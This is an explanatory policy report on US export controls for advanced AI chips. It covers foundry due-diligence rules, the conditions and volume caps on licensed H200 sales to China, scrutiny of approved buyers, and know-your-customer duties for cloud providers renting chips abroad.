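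The status of this program is a little uncertain. The AI Diffusion Rule divided it into "universal" and "national" approvals. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes the national kind as open to operators in most countries outside group D:5, after an intensive review by several agencies. This division is not among the parts of the Diffusion Rule known to remain in effect, so the 2024 version has presumably returned. Either way, the program should become more attractive, because many data centers in the five newly added countries have needed a license for chips since November 2026, and advance approval is of little use where no license is required.

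### The presumption for chip factories

Records of a sale don't help if the seller has misclassified the chip. A foundry that believes it is making an ordinary processor will not apply for an AI chip license, and neither BIS nor an auditor will find anything wrong in its records. BIS tried to fix this problem with the presumption in its January 2025 Due Diligence Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the presumption to every "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", which is any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. The category includes the processors in recent phones and many chips for laptops and network equipment. Unless a foundry or packager can rebut the presumption, it must treat such a chip as a 3A090.a chip meant for data centers and get a license wherever an AI chip would need one. The presumption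 applies only to foundries and packagers, not to phone retailers.

The 2025 rule offers three ways to rebut the presumption. In the first, the foundry can accept the designer's datasheet or other statement that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits, provided BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets BIS's criteria for an "authorized" one. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

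The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Alternatively, a packager on BIS's approved list can make the same statement. That list started with 24 companies, among them Amkor, ASE and TSMC. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text leaves out 2028.)

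The foundry can calculate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If the process fits 140 million, a die of 200 square millimeters counts as 28 billion, which is under the limit. This result is a maximum, and the true number may be well below it, so a chip that passes is certainly under the limit. In borderline cases, the foundry can instead estimate the number from the design file. The rule adds up all the advanced logic dies in the package, so two of these dies together would count as 56 billion and fail. It therefore covers customers who order smaller dies and have another firm combine them into a more powerful chip.

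In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut back these options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster. Such designers could never use the first route, so the cuts must apply to the transistor counts. BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

### Approved and authorized designers

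A committee of several US agencies approves applications. Applicants must describe their ownership and any links with governments or militaries, list the advanced chips they expect to design, explain how they will keep records, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply. A refusal creates no new license requirement, so applying carries less risk.

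Authorized status was meant to be an interim status for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. A designer qualifies if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

The interim arrangement for chip designers becomes narrower after 31 December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed this change from April to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It estimated that the delay would lead to 75 more applications, which are submitted as requests for advisory opinions, and 20 more approved designers. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the delay let designers in allied countries continue as before,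 without worrying that their status would run out in 180 days.

From January 2027, a designer is authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from the date of its application. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps the status until 29 June 2027 unless BIS decides sooner. Read literally, the rule treats early applicants worse, because one that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting would lose its authorized status at the start of 2027. BIS will have to either decide these cases promptly or extend the date again.

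### What the foundries send to BIS

A foundry that makes chips for an authorized designer must file a quarterly report if the chips fall under 3A090.a or it must presume that they do. The designer supplies information but does not file. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this arrangement because only a few foundries can make such chips, and they serve many designers. Under section 743.9 of the EAR, the quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due within 30 days. The first was due on 31 May 2025, and the seventh on 30 November 2026.

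For each authorized designer, the foundry must give BIS a name, an address and a contact, along with the names of the chips, their model numbers if known, and the quantity sold that quarter. The foundry must also attach a completed vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Every "yes" is a warning sign. The foundry must write down how it resolved each one, and any left unresolved counts as a red flag.

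Some of the form's questions will catch only careless people, such as whether the company lacks a website, whether its telephone code matches its address, and whether its email addresses use its own domain. An advanced chip costs many millions of dollars to design, so anyone who can commission one can afford a website. Other questions are harder to get around. The foundry must say whether the designer's senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Consolidated Screening List, whether any company in its ownership chain has its headquarters in a D:5 country, and whether money is coming from an unrelated firm in a third country. Overlap among engineers is hard to avoid because a front company will probably still need the engineers of the firm it is working for.

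The reports foundries file under section 743.9 don't cover most of the world's AI chips, because Nvidia and AMD are approved designers and foundries don't have to report their orders. Foundries also don't have to say who will finally use the chips they do report. The reports show BIS the orders of less familiar designers, who all rely on a handful of factories. That makes them a sensible place to look for a disguised Chinese order, but they will be of little help in finding an Nvidia server that has left Johor.

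BIS will also receive less information as it approves more designers, because a foundry can stop reporting on a designer once BIS has approved it. BIS has said it will keep monitoring licensing and trade data for approved companies and may impose reporting requirements on them if they cause concern.

Little is public about what BIS does with the reports. In the 2025 rule, it said they would give the government "visibility" into companies outside the initial list and allow it to act on any concerning information, but the rule sets out no procedure for checking the forms or comparing one foundry's answers with another's. Chris McGuire, criticizing the May 2026 guidance, suggested that BIS might not be enforcing the rule at all. Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026 that the rule remained in effect, and BIS would hardly have extended a deadline in April and tightened the presumption in November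 if it had abandoned the rule. It is unclear whether anyone at BIS reads the quarterly reports closely, and that depends partly on how many people the bureau can assign to them.

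## What does a license to sell AI chips to China require?

BIS demands much more evidence before it will license exports of advanced AI chips to China itself. From 2022 its default was to refuse these licenses, so exporters had little reason to apply. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how quickly a trained AI model can answer.

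Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, but its memory is faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 is far above them, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents companies from designing new models to fit under the limits, as Nvidia did after 2022.

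The chips must leave from the United States, because BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips to the United States and then export them. This lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff, which the White House announced the day before the rule took effect. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries. Exporting from the United States also helps enforcement a little, because each shipment produces an American export filing.

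The new policy covers only users in China and Macau. BIS would review an application to send H200s to a Tencent data center in Shenzhen case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial if the same chips were going to a Tencent data center in Johor, Malaysia.

### What the exporter must certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the license conditions in the rule. The exporter certifies that all of them are met, although much of the evidence is in China.

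| Condition | Who holds the evidence | Could BIS check it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the chip's specifications and how many units have gone to US customers for use in the US | Chip designer and server builders | Yes, from datasheets and sales records |
| Show that the export will not delay US orders | Exporter | Partly, from the order book |
| Show that the export will not divert factory capacity from US customers | Chip designer and foundry | Hardly, since it depends on what the foundry would otherwise make |
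| Stay within the 50 percent cap | Exporter | Mostly |
| Confirm that there is no military, weapons or listed user | Buyer | Names yes, actual use hardly |
| Describe the consignee's KYC procedures | Consignee in China | BIS can read the description but cannot easily see the practice |
| List remote users in China, Macau and six other countries | Cloud provider | BIS can screen the names but cannot tell whether any are missing |
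| Confirm that the cloud provider will restrict access to models trained on the chips | Cloud provider and its customers | Hardly |
| Describe physical security | Consignee in China | Only by visiting |
| Have an independent laboratory test every shipment | US laboratory | Yes |

The condition on American orders covers existing and new orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia may not send H200s to China if that would make a customer in Texas wait longer for newer models. BIS can compare the order book with delivery dates to check this. The promise about factory capacity is harder to check because nobody can observe what TSMC would have made instead. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to keep production forecasts and capacity reports, but these are largely the exporter's own estimates. An exporter can easily keep the promise if the H200s are already finished and in storage.

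The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that nobody on the Entity List will take part in the deal or get remote access. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of companies that it considers Chinese military companies. A company on that list can still qualify for a license, unless BIS decides that it also meets the EAR's definition of a military end user.

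The conditions for cloud providers are ambitious. A Chinese provider's customers are mostly in China, so the list of remote users has to include nearly everyone who will use the chips. But the list covers only the users the provider intends to serve, and the rule does not expressly require the exporter to update it when new users sign up.

The exporter must also verify that the provider will not transfer model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba and Tencent both rent out computing power and publish models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would bar them from publishing any model they trained on licensed H200s. BIS would notice such a model at once, but would then have to prove which chips the company had used.

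The laboratory test is the easiest condition to verify. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a sample of each batch. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loses confidence in a laboratory, it can revoke the laboratory's qualification, and exporters who use that laboratory lose case-by-case review until they find another. BIS's press release mentioned testing a chip's "performance and security", but the measurements listed in the rule all concern performance. A test can show that a chip sold as an H200 is no more powerful than an H200, but it can't show who will use the chip, which is the greater worry.

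BIS promises in the rule that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate can hardly include the time needed to gather the evidence, let alone check it. An applicant may also promise to submit the certification later, as long as BIS receives it before the chips leave, so BIS may approve a license before seeing the evidence.

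### How many chips may go to China?

The rule limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS measures both sides in TPP:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US

The American total covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. If that total is 100,000 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,800, their combined TPP is 1.58 billion. Exports may reach half of that, 790 million, which is 50,000 chips. When the chips are identical, halving the number of chips gives the same result.

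The cap appears to work as a running total. If the total for American customers later reaches 140,000 chips, the cap rises to 70,000, and an exporter that has already sent 50,000 could apply to send 20,000 more.

The rule caps shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, so at least two thirds of the chips that go to the two markets together must go to the United States. Some summaries make the cap sound looser. Morgan Lewis first describes it correctly, but then says that at least half of the product's supply serves the US market. Under that description, shipping 100,000 chips to American customers would allow another 100,000 to go to China, while the rule allows only 50,000.

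The rule is less clear about whose shipments count. Morgan Lewis reads it as basing the allowance on the exporter's own shipments, but the text refers only to the "aggregate" TPP on each side, which fits better with a single total for each chip model. Under that reading, if several server builders applied to export the same chip, they would need Nvidia's figures to work out how much of the allowance was left.

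BIS can count the exports from its own filings. American use is harder to establish, because Nvidia sells many chips to server builders and distributors who may send them abroad. If a front company in California bought 1,000 H200s and smuggled them out, the purchase would add 1,000 to the American total and 500 to the number that may lawfully go to China, until someone caught the company.

### What BIS approved and what Nvidia shipped

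BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. But the Commerce Department must hand them over if the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records for AI chips. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

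The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026, a period that begins shortly before the January rule. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 fell under the January policy, the cap would allow their export only once American customers had received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. BIS should know whether they have, because every applicant must report the American total.

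Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared about ten buyers and that none had received a delivery. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Mast's committee that exports had begun. He estimated that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

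The Chinese government was also restricting imports of the chips. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of the H200s the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Many of them may have gone to Hong Kong, which a license for China can cover because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

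Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. In the previous quarter, H200 shipments to customers in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

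These figures are hard to reconcile with *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), which cites the New York Times in reporting that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had sold that many for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $4,000. Most of them may be stock that Nvidia has not yet recorded as sold, or the number may be wrong.

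On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licenses therefore matter mainly as evidence of what BIS is willing to approve.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, criticized the choice of buyers, finding it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD do add up to 272,000 chips, or 31 percent, but the records show only that the sales were permitted, not that the chips were sent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. These facts weaken his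 criticism, but BIS could have considered a company's military ties before the Pentagon listed it.

The Commerce Department has responded to such criticism by citing the January rule and its "additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes".

### The buyer with the empty office

One approval raises doubts about how carefully BIS examines buyers. The Commerce Department cleared a company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) investigated the company for the New York Times, in a report that a Turkish newspaper republished as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. New Matrix gave an address in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, but its office appeared vacant. Mills recounts that Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road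 Capital, a private equity fund that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping China acquire sensitive semiconductor companies. AiSeek adds that New Matrix was 17 months old and its website showed no employees, job openings or company history.

Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved buyer in the same investigation, so New Matrix may not be an isolated case. The House committee also found that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales to Chinese companies, but the committee's announcement did not name them or say whether BIS had approved them.

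New Matrix matched several of the red flags that BIS tells sellers to look for. BIS had the power to demand answers before approving the license, and a visit to the office would have cost little.

There may be innocent explanations. A young company may not have moved into its office yet, or may assemble its servers elsewhere. The reporting gives no number of chips for New Matrix and does not show that any were diverted. The link to Wise Road may not have barred the sale either, because the Affiliates Rule, which might have extended Wise Road's restrictions to New Matrix, was suspended, and the size of any stake is unclear.

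The January conditions are also poorly suited to assemblers. They require descriptions of KYC procedures and physical security from the "ultimate consignee". If the license named New Matrix only as an intermediary that would pass on finished servers, the exporter may not have had to describe New Matrix's premises.

In the statements AsiaOne quotes, the Commerce Department and Nvidia defend the licensing without mentioning New Matrix. Staff may have had little time to look into the company. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressed them to speed up H200 approvals. The sources are anonymous, but their account would help explain how BIS approved a company that reporters could hardly find.

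### Should BIS allow these sales at all?

Kessler argued in January that export controls should change with technology, and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. In April, Jensen Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

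Chinese chipmakers have grown under the controls, and supporters of H200 sales can cite that growth. According to Mills, Chinese chipmakers held 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from roughly 95 percent in 2022. But these figures do not show that selling H200s would reverse the trend. Beijing has been reluctant to admit the chips even with American permission, which suggests that it wants its own industry to grow whether or not the United States sells them.

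Legal sales could also help enforcement. A company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to smuggle them, and the US government gets records of its purchases. The argument is weaker for the more powerful Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies still cannot buy under this policy.

Opponents think American chips would help China where it most needs help. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January all warned that wider access to these chips could strengthen China's AI industry and military, though they doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. Mast told the hearing that China would probably win the AI race if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

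The approved volumes support the opponents' argument. If every chip that BIS approved for China were an H200, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 1,100 times the 12 million above which the November 2026 rule restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. Renting a Chinese company 800 chips in Malaysia hardly seems more dangerous than selling it 100,000 in Shenzhen, where American officials have less access. The license conditions are supposed to compensate for this. But BIS can verify the promises about American supply and chip performance far better than the promises about Chinese users, and the military danger depends on those users. The policy is therefore easiest to defend for people who would accept the sales even if some of the chips served the Chinese military.

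## What must cloud providers check about their customers?

Renting out a chip is not in itself an export. The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rental moves none of these. The chips stay in the provider's building, and the customer only sends in data and gets results back. BIS has long taken the same view of hosted software. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that no export occurs when foreigners use a program on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

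A provider therefore needs no license just to take on a foreign customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it advanced computing power. That still seems to be true of most rentals inside the United States. BIS regulates the rental of chips abroad in several indirect ways.

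### How export rules reach a rental

If chips need a license to reach a data center, BIS can attach conditions about who may use them. Breaking a condition is a violation even if the rental alone would have been lawful. The licenses for H200s in China work this way, with their lists of remote users. But a data center in Malaysia that bought its chips before November 2026 usually needed no license for them, so BIS could not impose conditions this way.

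The EAR also restrict what US persons may do, whoever owns the equipment. US persons include American companies, citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. They need a license to support certain weapons programs or the military-intelligence agencies of China and some other countries. "Support" includes any service the person knows may help such a program or agency. An American engineer at a data center in Johor could break this rule by helping a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model, and so could an American company that rented chips in Virginia to the agency.

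On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement applying these older rules to AI training. It warned that someone may need a license if they know that chips will be used to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered sales of chips to cloud providers, changes in the use of chips already delivered, and support by US persons. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reads the statement, and the red flags BIS published at the same time, as a sign of how much diligence BIS expects.

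The statement has little effect on general-purpose models, because it applies only if the provider knows about the forbidden use. Suppose a Beijing startup rents 5,000 chips in Japan to train a chatbot, and a Chinese intelligence agency adopts the chatbot a year later. The provider had no reason to foresee that when it signed the contract, so it probably broke no rule.

The data-center control of November 2026 applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, regardless of what the model is for. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, if an overseas data center crosses that threshold after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. The rental is still not an export, but the change in the chips' use counts as a regulated transfer. The duty therefore falls directly on foreign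 operators, including those that never bought anything from an American company.

Morrison Foerster adds that an operator cannot escape the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings if the buildings are networked to work as one, and cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. One broad exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance and Alibaba could presumably use it for part of their business. Because the same chips can train a language model, a provider would have to find out whether the customer is actually running a recommender on them.

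Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Under that wording, they risk limits on their supply of new chips rather than a fine, perhaps because many of them acquired their existing chips legally.

The table applies these rules to a few rentals, assuming that the provider has no other Chinese customers and that each H100 counts as 15,800 TPP.

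| Rental | License under the data-center control? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s in Virginia to a Shenzhen company | Apparently not, because the chips never left the United States | Limits on US persons |
| 500 H100s in Malaysia to the same company | No, at 7.9 million TPP | Any conditions on the chips' own license |
| 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to the same company | Yes, at 31.6 million TPP | Any conditions on the chips' own license |
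| 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No, if the recommender exemption applies | Any conditions on the chips' own license |
| 50 H100s in Malaysia for Chinese military intelligence | No, at 0.8 million TPP | US persons need a license to help, and the older military-intelligence controls can cover the chips |

The first row is surprising because it means a Chinese company could rent more computing power in Virginia than in Malaysia without anyone needing a license. The control applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and chips that an American provider buys and keeps at home undergo none of these. This makes some sense, since American investigators can subpoena a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, but the company could train the same model in either place.

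### What conditions apply to data centers in the Gulf?

Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licenses since 2023, because both countries are in country group D:4. BIS can therefore put conditions on almost every large data center there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish the license conditions.

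The announcement leaves open how often the companies must report, whether they must name their customers, and who inspects the buildings. The closest published model is the validated end-user program for data centers, under which companies report on their inventory and customers twice a year. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Gulf licenses require something similar or stricter.

Customer checks matter a great deal at this size. Even if each GB300 provided only about 36,000 TPP, like the older B200, 35,000 of them would provide 1.26 billion TPP, which is 105 times the threshold in the November rule. An operator that let Chinese companies use just 1 percent of its capacity would exceed that threshold, and an inspector could not detect this by confirming that every chip was in place.

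### A know-your-customer scheme for computing power

Egan and Heim make the most detailed proposal for checking cloud customers. Microsoft had already called for such checks in 2023, and in January 2021 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record the identity of foreign customers, to combat malicious hacking.

Egan and Heim base their scheme on banking rules. Banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, examine risky customers more closely, watch for changes, and report suspicious activity to the government. A cloud provider would do much the same for any customer that used enough computing power to train a leading AI model. It would collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and the owners' names, home addresses and identity numbers, and check these details against government registries. It would also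 ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

Some customers would then count as high-risk, and the provider would report them to the government. Signs of risk would include:

- a match on the Entity List
- directors or senior managers with current ties to research institutions in a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- internet addresses in a country of concern, or large flows of data to and from one
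- a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need

Egan and Heim wanted to keep the export controls themselves narrow, requiring a license only for large cloud rentals to companies on the Entity List. They expressly did not propose extending controls to other Chinese companies. They opposed a blanket ban because a provider can limit or cut off a rental at any time, whereas a chip shipped to China is out of reach. They thought the United States should first learn who was renting what.

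The November 2026 BIS rule restricts large cloud rentals abroad for every company based in China, whether or not it is on a US restricted-party list, but cloud providers still have no general duty to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. The new control also does not cover a listed company headquartered in Pakistan, which is outside country group D:5.

### What does a bill show?

The scheme depends on an estimate of how much computing a customer has done. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they already have most of the numbers:

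operations = peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer's program actually achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. It uses them for 30 days at 40 percent utilization. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

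10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Outside researchers estimate that training it took around 2 × 10^25 operations. At that threshold, checks would apply to the customer with 1,000 chips after about 19 months and to a customer with 10,000 chips after 58 days. Egan and Heim also proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which the larger customer would reach after 29 and 46 days. In practice the provider would know about the larger customer much sooner, because rentals of 10,000 chips are arranged through its sales department.

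A customer's bill shows the type of chip, the number of chips, the hours and who paid. The order usually also shows how the customer wants the chips connected, which is a useful clue because training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips. The provider can also see sudden changes, such as when a customer that said it would run a small chatbot asks for a cluster suited to training.

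But the provider has to guess the utilization, and it may not know which number format the customer is using. For the same bill, the 1,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in the month at 20 percent utilization on 16-bit numbers, or five times as many (2.6 × 10^24) at 50 percent on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. An error of this size may be tolerable for a threshold that only the largest developers approach.

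Providers have a harder time telling what the computing was for. Training a model can keep thousands of chips busy, and so can running a finished one for millions of users. Even if the provider is sure that the customer is training a model, it can learn little about that model from the total computing used, because developers run many experiments first. Egan and Heim estimate that the whole process can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. The bill also does not show what data the model learned from or who will use it. If the customer rents the chips to someone else, the bill lists only the customer.

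In November 2026, BIS chose a different measure, TPP, which is a speed. The threshold of 12,000,000 therefore limits how much capacity Chinese companies have at one time. This is easier to check, because the operator only has to count the chips it has assigned to them, but it ignores how long they keep the chips. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 750 for a year does not. If both run their chips at 40 percent utilization, the second performs nearly 140 times as many operations. Its total of about 9 × 10^24 is almost half the estimate for training GPT-4.

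A company can also divide its orders to stay below a reporting limit. Bank customers did this once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made the practice a crime. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers and stay below BIS's limit at each one. It could not easily train one large model across them, because the connections between sites are slow, but it could run experiments or serve users. The providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, although American antitrust law may restrict what competitors share. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that let two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest.

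### What has become of the proposals?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out President Trump's 2021 order. The rule would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to have a written program for identifying foreign customers and their owners, and to certify it to the department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in malicious hacking. The department could have barred certain customers, or customers from certain countries, from opening accounts.

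The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The requirement to report AI training lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The requirement to identify customers rests on an earlier order, from 2021, so the department could still finish that part of the rule.

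A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, to expressly cover remote access by foreigners when the use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill would let BIS require a license for the rental rather than for the chip, and so reach the 5,000 H100s in Virginia, but it would not by itself require providers to check their customers. Morrison Foerster expects that it would also simplify enforcement, though the firm considers BIS's existing authority over remote access broad.

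The November rule makes the bill less urgent, because BIS has now restricted large rentals abroad without the bill. The bill might still protect BIS in court, where a provider might challenge the rule's premise that a data center "transfers" a chip when it takes on too many Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster already calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier rentals "contestable".

In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill suggests that the law requires little of providers, since Congress would hardly need to allow voluntary reports if providers already had to report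 suspicious customers.

As of December 2026, a provider's duties depend mostly on where its chips are. An operator abroad has to check its customers for Chinese ownership to know whether it needs a license. Morrison Foerster recommends that providers log who used the machines, when and from where, and write audit and termination rights into their contracts. An American provider with chips at home should screen for military-intelligence users and keep its staff from helping them, but it has no comparable duty to trace every customer's parent company.

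### Privacy, cost and lost business

Cloud providers sell privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider cannot read it. Providers would resist any rule that made them inspect that work, and customers with valuable models might leave. Egan and Heim answer that providers don't have to inspect it, because the customer's order and bill already contain the information the scheme needs. That is convincing for code and data, but less so for personal information, since the scheme would have providers collect the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners. Banks collect the same details, but each additional company that stores them increases the risk of a leak.

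Confidentiality also limits the checks, because a provider that isn't allowed to see a customer's work has to accept the customer's description of it. Providers could compare that description with the customer's known business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate such comparisons low in effectiveness. They give a medium rating to audits of how much computing power a provider has supplied to each customer.

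The objection about cost also comes from banking, where US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that their threshold would affect only a handful of customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, and a few large providers that could afford to comply. Customers of that size already negotiate with sales staff, who have to check that the customer can pay.

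This reply works for the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, but only partly for the November rule. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, so the rule affects much smaller customers. It also seems to add together the computing power of all a data center's customers from D:5 countries and Macau, though the summary of the rule is not entirely clear on this, since it refers in places to computing power for "an entity". If the rule does combine them, 200 Chinese companies with four H100s each would put an operator over the limit, and the operator would have to know where every small customer's parent company is. BIS could remove much of this burden by counting only customers above a certain size, and the open comment period is an obvious time to ask for that.

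Providers also worry that if only American companies question their customers, some customers will move to foreign competitors, and the United States will lose both the revenue and the ability to see what those customers are doing. Egan and Heim share this concern and recommend setting common standards with allied governments, enforced if necessary by withholding chips. The November rule partly achieves this because it applies wherever the chips are, so it binds a Malaysian operator as much as an American one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements.

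Those threats work only while foreign data centers want American chips. A provider that uses Huawei's processors can rent them to anyone without asking BIS, though it will probably have fewer and slower machines. For now, operators in Southeast Asia that built data centers for Chinese customers are likely to lose the most business. BIS is relying on these operators to ask who owns those customers, even though they have the strongest reason to avoid asking.

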